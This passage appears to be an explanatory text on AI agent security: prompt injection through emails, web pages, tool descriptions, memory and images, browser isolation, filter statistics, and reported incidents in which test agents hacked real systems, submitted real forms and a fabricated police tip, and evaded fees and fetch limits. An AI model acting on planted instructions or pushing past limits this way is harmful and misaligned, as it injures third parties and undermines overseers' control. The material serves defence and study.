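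The remedy is to check the page again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues' software records changes to the page while the model plans, then inspects that record just before the click. If a change could affect the action, the software cancels it and tells the user. This cuts the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, which in the fare example reduces the chance of a change to about 0.02%. A dishonest seller could still time a change to fall within the gap. Closing it completely requires checking and purchasing in one step, and Jiang and colleagues note that web pages offer no standard way to do this. A booking service with an API could do it by accepting a maximum price with the order and rejecting the order if the fare is higher.

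The software also has to distinguish the changes that matter from those that don't. Su and colleagues tested an existing method that checks whether the area around the button has changed before each click. On web pages that change by themselves, a large model completed 33.3% of tasks with this check and 39.5% without it, mostly because the method couldn't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that made the click wrong. Their own system, NightWatch, uses a small model to watch the screen and answer fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the button is still there. Simple rules then interrupt the main model's reasoning, cancel its action or let it continue.

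With NightWatch, stale actions fell from 17.4% to 8.3% of steps on 100 OSWorld tasks, while the share of tasks completed stayed about the same. Cancelling an action makes the model restart its reasoning but doesn't speed up that reasoning. If the screen changes faster than the model can reason, every plan will be out of date before the agent can carry it out.

An approval is easier to recheck if it includes the conditions it depends on. If a traveller approves "the 15:05, for up to £60" instead of just saying "yes", the software can confirm the train and the fare just before paying and ask the traveller again if either has changed.

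A check made before an action can't detect a change that happens afterward. In one Realtime-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly closed bookings for two cancelled cruises, but an update at 100 seconds reopened one of them. The model received a screenshot showing the change six seconds later, waited ten seconds and moved on, so customers could still book a cruise that wasn't running. To catch the error, the model would have needed to check again at the end of the task.

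## Attacks through web pages, tool results and sensors

Rechecking a page just before acting protects an agent from using an outdated price, but it helps much less when the page's author is trying to steer the agent. A connected agent reads emails, web pages and tool results from people its user has never met, and any of them could be an attacker. Some attackers plant instructions for the agent to follow, which is called prompt injection. Others supply false information, which can mislead even an agent that follows instructions only from its user.

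### Instructions and data in one stream

Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. When a customer types a name into a booking form, a well-written program passes it to the database as a value, separate from any commands. The database therefore won't run the name, even if it resembles a command.

The harness around a language model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and every observation into one context, with no separate place for any of them. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025), describes them as "glued together into a sequence of tokens". In the notation of *ReAct*, the policy π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *c<sub>t</sub>*) selects an action *a<sub>t</sub>* based on the whole context *c<sub>t</sub>*, and a stranger's email is as much a part of that context as the user's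 request.

Developers mark where each part of the input came from, and they train models to give the user's words more weight than text from a web page. But the marks are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and the model follows them only because it was trained to. It ignores a stranger's instructions most of the time, which is less reliable than the protection of a parameterized database query, where a supplied value is never executed as a command.

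A strict rule against following instructions in an observation would prevent a model from doing many tasks. Someone who asks an assistant to deal with their inbox probably wants it to answer their manager's request for the April figures, which is an instruction from someone else. The model has to judge which instructions its user would want it to follow.

### From an email to a leak

Anthropic illustrates prompt injection with an email whose hidden text asks an agent to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. Suppose that email goes to an office worker whose assistant can read and send mail:

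1. The email arrives on Monday night, looking like a supplier's newsletter. Nothing happens yet, because a mail program only displays it.
2. On Tuesday morning, the worker asks for a summary of the new mail. The model requests the messages, and the harness adds all of them to the context.
3. The model treats the hidden text as part of its task. It outputs a request to find the internal messages and another to forward them.
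4. The harness finds both requests correctly formed and attaches the worker's login. The mail server sends the messages, since the worker is allowed to send mail.
5. The model writes the summary. The worker reads it, finds it accurate and goes to a meeting.

The attacker now has the messages, and nobody can get them back. Only the third step went wrong. The mail server had no means of checking whether the worker had asked for the transfer, just as Tymshare's operating system had no means of checking whose authority the compiler was using. The accurate summary doesn't show that the agent did only what the worker asked. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test of office work in which agents often delivered a correct result but also did something nobody had authorised.

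The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the worker, because the same email can go to any number of people. If the attack works on one agent in a thousand, sending it to 100,000 people who use such an agent would still produce about 100 leaks.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, considers three things dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The email assistant has all three. If an attacker needs all three to steal data, removing any one should prevent the theft, but each is hard to remove completely in practice.

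An agent can't leak private data if it has no access to any. But an agent that works in its user's browser can see whatever the user has logged in to. To keep private data from it, a developer would have to give it a separate browser that isn't logged in to the user's accounts, and then it couldn't check a bank balance or change a booking. Attackers may also have goals that don't require private data. The security company Gray Swan's attack scenarios include destroying files and making payments.

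Excluding untrusted content would prevent injection, but this is hard because strangers can write in many places that look internal. AgentWiki describes a support agent that read customers' tickets and had full access to a company's database. The agent followed instructions in a ticket without violating any database permission. In another case, an attacker put instructions in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding tool. An AI system that sorted these reports read the title, and the attacker eventually stole publishing credentials and released a malicious version of Cline.

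Blocking outside communication is the most promising of the three, but it requires finding every channel. The support agent had no email tool, yet it could write ticket replies that the attacker could read. Fetching a page also sends out an address, as the section on browsing explained. Even an agent's ordinary choices can reveal private information. *AgentTell* (2026) uses 100 tasks to measure whether a website can infer private facts from a browser agent's choices on the site, when the page contains no hostile text and doesn't ask for those facts. For example, an agent that has read its user's medical mail might pick the sugar-free option on a catering form, and the caterer could infer something about the user's health.

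Removing one element completely stops the theft in the email example, but it does not stop an attacker from making the agent delete something. The "Rule of Two" from Meta's security researchers covers more of these cases by replacing outside communication with a broader element, the ability to communicate externally or change the state of a system. Under this rule, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of the three elements. The rule would still allow an unsupervised agent to read strangers' text and change systems that the developer considers unimportant, so it depends on the developer correctly judging which systems are unimportant.

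### The same-origin policy and AI browsers

Since 1995, browsers have guarded against data theft with the *same-origin policy*, which stops a script on one website from reading data that belongs to another. An *origin* is the combination of a page's protocol (http or https), host name and port number, and the browser grants access only if all three match. This lets someone keep a bank's page open beside an untrustworthy one. The policy applies even when one page is embedded in another, as advertisements often are. It restricts only scripts, so a person can still copy text from one site and paste it into another.

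An AI agent in a browser can copy and paste like a person. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven AI browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. They built test pages, some of which embedded pages from other sites, and checked what each agent could read and do. They also ran a basic injection test, in which the user asked the agent to follow the page's instructions.

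| Browser | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Types into pages for the user | Followed the page in the basic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The danger comes from combining the first two abilities. A hostile advertisement inside a mail page could contain instructions for the agent to copy the user's messages into a form the advertiser controls. The researchers carried out this kind of theft between test pages in Atlas, both from an embedded page to the page around it and the reverse. In Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, they found the conditions for the attack but no injection that worked. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome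 could also read passwords that the screen showed only as dots.

According to the University of Washington, OpenAI and Perplexity declined the researchers' report, Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond, and Google, Microsoft and Brave had productive exchanges with the researchers. OpenAI said it declined because the report lacked a complete prompt injection attack. That objection has some merit, because an agent is easier to steer when its user has told it to follow the page than when the user has asked for something else.

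Later tests used ordinary requests. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent handle private information on one page, such as a bank or pharmacy account, and then do a routine task, such as posting a comment, on a second page that contained planted instructions. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, wrote the private information into the second page in 99 of 150 runs. The test pages were synthetic, but another browser, BrowserOS, also leaked information at high rates in a smaller trial with saved copies of real pages. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that in August the security company Zenity Labs took control of agents in five browsers, including the three for which the Washington researchers had found no working injection.

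BrowserOS also leaked data with no attacker involved. Every time a user asked it to summarise a page and write the summary in a box on that page, it included private data from an embedded page of another site. Wang and colleagues found no such leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other and there were no planted instructions.

The security firm Trail of Bits ran separate tests and reached the same conclusion in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), which recommends extending the same-origin policy to the agents themselves. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that until such a safeguard exists, the protection between two websites is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection.

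### Tool descriptions and stored notes

A tool description can contain a hostile instruction, which the agent reads before it takes any action. The harness loads the descriptions of all available tools at the start, including those from outside MCP servers, and users rarely see them. A description could therefore influence how the model uses other tools, even if the model never calls the tool it describes. A developer can review the descriptions, but a server can change its tool list later. Written rules are a weak defense because they enter the context as more text. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the rule files developers write for agents that found 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

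An attack can remain in an agent's memory after the page that carried it has closed. In one experiment that Shah and Kathrotia describe, a web agent read a manipulated product page and saved the planted instructions to its memory. It later recalled them on other websites, where they got past its permission checks. Researchers at the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab found that text planted in memory files could affect the current session and later ones, though results differed greatly between systems.

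Memory makes it harder for a model to judge whether to follow a request, because its notes may not record where the request came from. An agent may recognise a suspicious request on a web page and ignore it. If a shortened version later appears in its notes without the page's address, the agent may mistake it for something the user asked for.

### Images, sound and physical signs

Instructions can also reach a model through images. The simplest case is readable text in a picture or screenshot, which the image encoder passes on with the rest of the image. Wang and colleagues also mention an attack that makes small changes to a page's appearance, calculated to push the model towards an action the attacker has chosen. A person viewing the page might notice nothing unusual. The attack's designers needed access to the internals of the system they attacked, which outsiders don't have for most commercial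 models.

A user watching the screen wouldn't see every attack, even if all the text on it were readable. All seven browsers in the Washington study read parts of a page that the user had scrolled out of view, and Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read hidden elements.

An attacker can target an AI system through its camera or microphone without access to any website or account. Smart glasses that read a menu aloud will also read a poster on the wall behind it, which may contain instructions written for the AI in the glasses. A blind wearer would have no way to notice. Sound is a particular problem for streaming models. MiniCPM-o 4.5, for example, has to distinguish requests by its owner from those by a visitor or a television mainly by how they sound.

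Anthropic's published prompt injection tests cover coding, tool use, computer use and browsing. They include attacks in screenshots but give no success rate for attacks through spoken instructions or street signs, which would be less dependable because of lighting, distance and noise. A low attack success rate on web pages is therefore weak evidence of how well AI in glasses or robots would resist attacks.

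### False data without hidden instructions

An agent that obeyed only its user would be immune to prompt injection but could still do what an attacker wants. Suppose a user asks for their bank's phone number, and the agent takes it from a fraudulent copy of the bank's website. The user then calls the fraudster, even though the agent followed the user's request exactly.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider a slower version of this attack. The agent may recognise the site as fraudulent when it visits, but the number stays in its stored history. Weeks later, the agent may be unable to tell that number from the real one. The researchers didn't carry out this attack, but they saw behaviour that could make it possible. Atlas sometimes confused which page a stored fact had come from, and Comet combined facts from several of their test sites into one answer.

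Storing information can also make it seem more reliable than it was. Shah and Kathrotia report a study of software that merges an agent's memories over time. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the merged notes kept a claim but dropped the limits on how far the agent should rely on it. A filter that searches for hidden instructions won't catch this, because a wrong phone number, for example, looks the same as a correct one.

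Some companies use agents to run their computer systems, and these agents decide what to do based on *telemetry*, the measurements and error reports that the systems produce. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which manipulated telemetry steered such agents. An outsider can sometimes influence telemetry without breaking in, because error reports often include part of what a visitor typed.

A deliberately false reading is harder to detect than a broken sensor. In the heated cell block example, a second thermometer revealed the slipped probe because the two readings disagreed. An attacker who controls the small computer that both thermometers report through can lower both readings by 6 °C. The readings then agree, the interlock doesn't trip and the cells die at 43 °C. A second sensor protects against tampering only if an attacker can't reach both sensors in the same way. It could be, for example,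 a simple thermal switch wired directly to the heater.

The same reasoning applies to tool results. If a dishonest operator's booking tool reports a payment that never happened, querying the tool again will produce the same answer. The agent needs to check a different source, such as the bank's own record.

### Training and filters

Developers train models to carry on with the user's task when they encounter planted instructions, and also add filters around the models. Anthropic uses two kinds of filter. *Probes* check tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier checks the model's tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. In Anthropic's "auto mode", an attack has to get past both. If each filter missed 10% of attacks and they failed independently, 1% would get through, but the rate would be closer to 10% if attacks that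 evade one filter also tend to evade the other.

AI agents have quickly become better at resisting these attacks. In an early test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, an agent built on a leading model followed planted instructions in about a quarter of cases. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through a computer's screen worked 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts worked in 78.6% of scenarios, which corresponds to 11 of 14. In September, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on 14 computer-use scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each, and an attack worked in two.

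Gray Swan built a benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute and others that compares developers' models, using attacks submitted in public competitions. In the September version, an attacker given 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1. The figure was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. The gap is large, although the results come from Anthropic's own system card and it is not known which extra safeguards the other companies' services had switched on.

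The next table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in Anthropic's September tests, first without the injection filters and then with them. All the models used extended reasoning.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% → 2.05% | 2.68% → 0.39% | 0.3% → 0.09% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% → 12.80% | 90.93% → 18.21% | 19.47% → 15.76% |
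| Computer use | 0.07% → 0.07% | 0.18% → 0.18% | 2.25% → 1.46% |
| Browsing, auto mode | 2.64% → 0% | 2.09% → 0% | 0.28% → 0% |

Fable 5.1's poor results against coding attacks are due to another safeguard, meant to prevent misuse for hacking, which passes suspicious requests to the older Opus 4.8 to answer. Every successful coding attack on Fable 5.1 went through Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. This is good evidence that Fable 5.1 resists these attacks, but the safeguard doesn't select requests at random and may have diverted the attacks most likely to work.

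### Attackers who adapt

The first two rows of the table show how much a result depends on the attacker. Gray Swan developed the older attacking program against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. It trained the stronger program for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 without filters, the older program had a success rate of 2.68% and the stronger one had a rate of 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios.

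A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to defend against over time because developers know what is in it, or at least what similar attacks look like. Real attackers can study the current defence and adapt. Small updates to a test can noticeably change its results. In July, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 5 had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Two months later, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added, the figure for the same model was 4.8%.

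Academic tests show the same pattern in other companies' models. Wang and colleagues used hand-written instructions to try to make BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leak private data into Reddit pages. They succeeded in about 20% of runs, averaged over ten kinds of private page. When a program refined the instructions based on the agent's responses, the average rose to about 54%.

Filters make each attack attempt less likely to succeed but may not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With the filters on, *p* was 18.21% for Opus 5 against the stronger attacker, which gives a 98% chance of at least one success within 20 attempts. In the test, which allowed 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, with or without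 filters.

Anthropic replies that this test deliberately favours the attacker, who practises on the same scenarios the test uses and gets many tries at each. Outside a test, attackers don't know exactly how their target has set up an agent, and repeated attempts make it more likely that somebody will notice. Both points are fair for an attack on one particular company but weaker for an email sent to thousands of inboxes, because each recipient gets it only once and the attacker needs only a few successes. An attacker can also practise on their own account with the same product.

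The zero success rates for browsing should also be read with caution. The Decoder reported in July that Opus 5 might have solved injection in browsers, after no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with auto mode on. In the September test, Anthropic's testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models, so the attackers hadn't adapted to the defences under test. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%.

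Few of those involved expect training to solve prompt injection completely. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) calls prevention impossible in the general case but accepts that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. Roesner and Kohlbrenner go further and recommend avoiding AI browsers for now. Their tests predate the models in the table, so that advice may be too strict for someone who uses a recent model with all its filters to compare train times. It is easier to defend for a browser logged in to a bank, where a single successful attack could be expensive. Limits outside the model, such as tracking which site each piece of data came from, would still work there after an attack has got past the model.

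## Unrequested actions and isolation from live networks

An agent can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. During 2026, AI developers and independent testers found that agents working on tests or routine research had broken into real systems, submitted real forms and taken data without paying for it. Nobody had planted instructions for these agents. They were trying to finish tasks their developers had set, and their mistakes affected other people because the agents could reach the live internet.

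### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack to learn which safeguards it needs. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find hidden information. The model runs without the filters that normally block hacking requests, because they would hide what it can do. The exercise is therefore safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

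Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes exercises in which three models reached real systems. The prompt told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

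| Model | Consequence | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside organisations' systems | Not yet studied in depth, but the model had tried and failed to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied a real company's user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
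| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Concluded that it was still in a simulation and continued |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised that the application was real and stopped |

Opus 4.7 attacked the real company because it had the same name as the fictional target, which the model couldn't reach. The models didn't have to break out of anything, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction on that point. A later Axios article, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, cites an unnamed source who said the exercises had internet access on purpose, for realism, and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures. That is hard to reconcile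 with Anthropic's statement that neither company knew about the open connection. On either account, nobody had made sure the prompt matched the network.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and didn't tell them to avoid using it. Axios reported that the institute recorded 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to get malicious code into a public project. The institute isn't sure when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

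In another case, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI has also disclosed a case from Irregular's exercises that closely resembles the Opus 4.7 one, including the shared company name.

### The Australian Medicare portal

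In June, an OpenAI agent was doing ordinary research on per-person government spending on skin medicines in Victorian communities. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that the agent failed to get the figures by the normal route, then used a flaw in the Medicare statistics service to reach internal files. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* adds that the agent viewed unpublished aggregate statistics and file names, but no individual records, which the portal doesn't hold.

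OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend. The Australian government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. The government was angry partly because the breach began on 18 June but OpenAI did not report it until 10 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

The agent reached Medicare while searching for statistics, and other agents overstepped in similar work. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents also retrieved configuration details from a Victorian health reporting system and inferred hidden details of a fire-history database in New South Wales.

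### Real forms, an invented tip and unpaid data

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers cases that the company considers much less serious than the hacking incidents and says had minimal impact. They may still be more relevant to most users, because they arose from tasks like searching the web and filling in forms. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour *persistence*, meaning that a model works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given.

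In one test, an unreleased model had to complete a practice copy of a government form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that several times, when the copy failed to open or the model accidentally closed it, the model went to the government's website and submitted the real form. In a different test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission. According to Search Engine Journal, it submitted the form several times anyway, because it wrongly predicted that another confirmation page would follow.

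Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* cites a department spokesman who said all 20 were incomplete and so weren't processed. Reports differ on the dates. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) gives May and August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who put 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. PJ Media's account is more credible because it attributes the dates to an official and gives a number for each, but both reports are secondary and the year remains uncertain. If it was 2025, most of the applications came months before any of the hacking incidents, and the problem is older than the newest models.

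Cross links the applications to practice environments that failed to load, which would make them part of the practice-form case. This link is plausible, but PJ Media notes that Anthropic hasn't named the agency whose form the model submitted.

The police tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but didn't explicitly forbid submitting forms.

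Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The blank name and contact fields fit that explanation, and the text would have been harmless as an example in a chat window. But a detective who received it would have had no way to know it was a sample, and might have spent days looking for a person who didn't exist.

Claude Mythos 5 twice obtained public data without paying the required fee. In a test, it sought data from a local government's property map to work out where a photograph came from. Anthropic had restricted its ability to click through web pages, so it took the data directly from the map's server. In the other case, it queried a state agency's database while helping an Anthropic researcher. Both sites gave any visitor the access token the model used, so the technical barrier was weak, but the researcher should have had the chance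 to pay the fee or do without the data.

Search Engine Journal also reports that when a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in the university's server to run the calculation there. It says several models, including Opus 5, evaded a limit that Anthropic had placed on some page-fetching tools partly to block prompt injection. The models were trying to finish a harmless task, but evading the limit weakened a defence against attackers.

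### False statements and impossible tasks

In July, Anthropic considered its hacking incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The prompt had said there was no internet access, so a model could reasonably assume a real company was part of the exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly stresses that no model had decided to break out.

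By September, Anthropic had changed its view and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its researchers had shown the results of Mythos 5's tool calls, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement after only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently once it was committed to a plan.

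The researchers also restarted the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, with the preceding text edited to make the internet look more real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the share in which it carried on stayed at about 45%. It stopped publishing the package by the original route only when a line stated unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The false prompt therefore seems to have helped cause the incident, but correcting the model's stated view wasn't enough to change what it did.

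A false statement about the network also can't explain the British case, where the testers had opened the connection on purpose, or the Medicare case, where the agent's job was to look things up online.

Impossible tasks account for more of the incidents. Opus 4.7 and the research model couldn't reach their targets, the practice form didn't load, and the university's tool returned an error. Anthropic notes that many of the October cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. The police tip is an exception, since the model could have written its example without sending it. An impossible task explains why a model looked for another route, but not why it didn't stop and report the problem.

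### Training and recklessness

One reason a model might not stop is that training rewarded it for carrying on. Anthropic tested this idea in an experiment described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It trained a model on 80 of its real training environments that allowed *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing the assigned task. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

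The experiment compares one model before and after training, so it is good evidence that such training can produce this behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the actual incidents, because Anthropic picked the 80 environments for their flaws and its normal training contains a smaller share of flawed environments. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments in April, it flagged just over 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It also found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which had not become more common during training.

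Persistence is hard to train away because users want it. When an agent gets an error message about a date, for example, it should correct the date and try again. A fee or a refusal is different because it is a limit somebody has chosen. A model that was rewarded for getting past both kinds of obstacle may not have learned to distinguish them.

Anthropic also blames recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep trying to solve a task even when this could do harm. The best evidence comes from a simulated copy of the package incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. Because the task was the same, the difference must come from the models. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm a real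 company.

These explanations are compatible, and most of the incidents probably had several causes. The experiments can show that a change to the prompt or the training altered what a model did, but not what it believed. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), a Russian account of the October report, quotes Anthropic's warning that a model's explanations of its actions are not a reliable guide to its motives. For example, when researchers presented a question about possible harm as a private note, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise.

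The incidents also don't show how often agents behave like this. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which agents had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. That would be a fair estimate of the risk only if every run had offered the same opportunity, but many may have had no open connection.

### How isolation works

Isolation limits the damage whichever explanation is right. After the October report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start, according to Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*.

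A sandbox is typically a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software with its own files and network connections. The agent's commands run inside it, so a command that deletes every file deletes only the sandbox's files. The model usually runs on the developer's servers, so the sandbox needs one connection to the outside. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block all other outbound traffic by default in cybersecurity tests.

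Allowing only a short list of addresses is safer than blocking a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can list every website an agent might find. The restriction also has to cover every machine the agent can reach. Mythos 5 got to the real internet using login details it found within its exercise, so restricting only its own machine might not have stopped it.

Anthropic also wants the key that authorises calls to the model to stay outside the sandbox. A small relay program can hold the key and attach it to each request, much as the harness attaches the traveller's login to a booking. The agent can then use the connection without seeing the key. If the key were in a file inside the sandbox, the agent could copy it or use it for something else.

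A sandbox with a mistake in its settings may look exactly like a sound one, so Anthropic asks testers to verify the settings before every evaluation. The basic check is cheap, since a short program can try to reach a few outside addresses and cancel the run if any of them answers. Before a series of runs, testers should also do the following:

1. Have the model examine the sandbox's settings for weaknesses.
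2. Ask it to try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise closely, with no internet connection and ideally with a second sandbox around the first.
3. Confirm that the task has a solution, so that the model has less reason to look for one elsewhere.

The number of runs is one reason for such care. A model that did something harmful in one run out of 10,000 would have about a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 5,000 runs.

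Isolation can still fail, as it did when OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic has since moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes. In a review of recent tests, Anthropic found that models had exploited various mistakes in the sandboxes' settings, but none of these led to a breach of outside systems. It has also added software that blocks escape attempts as they happen.

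### Instructions in place of claims

Anthropic's other change costs almost nothing. It now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". The two sentences have the same effect when the sandbox works, but not when it fails:

| Connection | "You do not have internet access" | "You should not access the internet" |
|---|---|---|
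| Closed, as planned | True | Nothing to prevent |
| Open by mistake | False, and makes real systems look simulated | Still tells the model what to do |

The prompt should also list the targets and the permitted actions. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four hacking cases specified which systems were part of the exercise, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement would probably have kept the models off the internet.

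An instruction becomes less effective as the model takes more turns after it. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to interact only with the systems its task named. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time. With three of the model's own turns in between, it stopped 40% of the time, and without a reminder it never did. The model was already pursuing a harmful plan in these trials, so an instruction given at the start might stay effective for longer. But the full run had 1,881 actions, and the instruction would have to work throughout.

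Instructions also have gaps. The rules for the police-tip test covered accounts but not forms, and whoever wrote them probably didn't anticipate a murder inquiry. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the October report, Anthropic accepts that clearer tasks might have prevented some failures, but points out that real users give ambiguous tasks every day.

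### Offline tests and the live internet

Developers can test web tasks in a closed sandbox by giving the agent saved copies of websites. A copied form can accept a submission without sending it anywhere. The copy protects people only if the agent can't reach the original. The practice government form was also a copy, but the agent could still reach the live site. If outbound traffic had been blocked, the missing form would only have caused the test to fail.

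After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring work reliably. It has moved some tests offline and dropped some public ones. Not every test can move offline, because public benchmarks for web search normally use the live internet and a saved copy contains only the pages someone saved. Those pages also don't change, so evaluators can't use them to test how an agent handles a fare that changes while the model is processing.

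A model may also behave differently because it recognises the copy as artificial. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously fake to the next. Hsu and Arnesen's study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test, which would make offline results too flattering.

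Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may, for example, treat a warning as part of a puzzle. The results of an artificial test can therefore be wrong in either direction. They are still useful for comparing models, because OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

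The study compared tests with real use, but it didn't compare offline tests with live ones. An agent may recognise a live test as a test, so live access wouldn't necessarily make the results more accurate. Live access is easiest to justify when a test depends on it, such as a test of whether an agent can cope with a website that changes. It is hardest to justify for hacking tests, where the task is to break into something and the usual filters are off. The UK AI Security Institute, which had wanted realistic tests, is now building controls that restrict when its agents can go online. Anthropic says it will consider internet access for outside tests of unreleased models case by case, depending on whether it and the testers can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

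Agents already in use can't be fully isolated from live networks. Anthropic's October report announced no change to web access in its customer products, and an assistant that books trains has to connect to the rail company. Its developer can block every other address, but the assistant could still cancel the wrong booking with the rail company.

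## Permissions for actions

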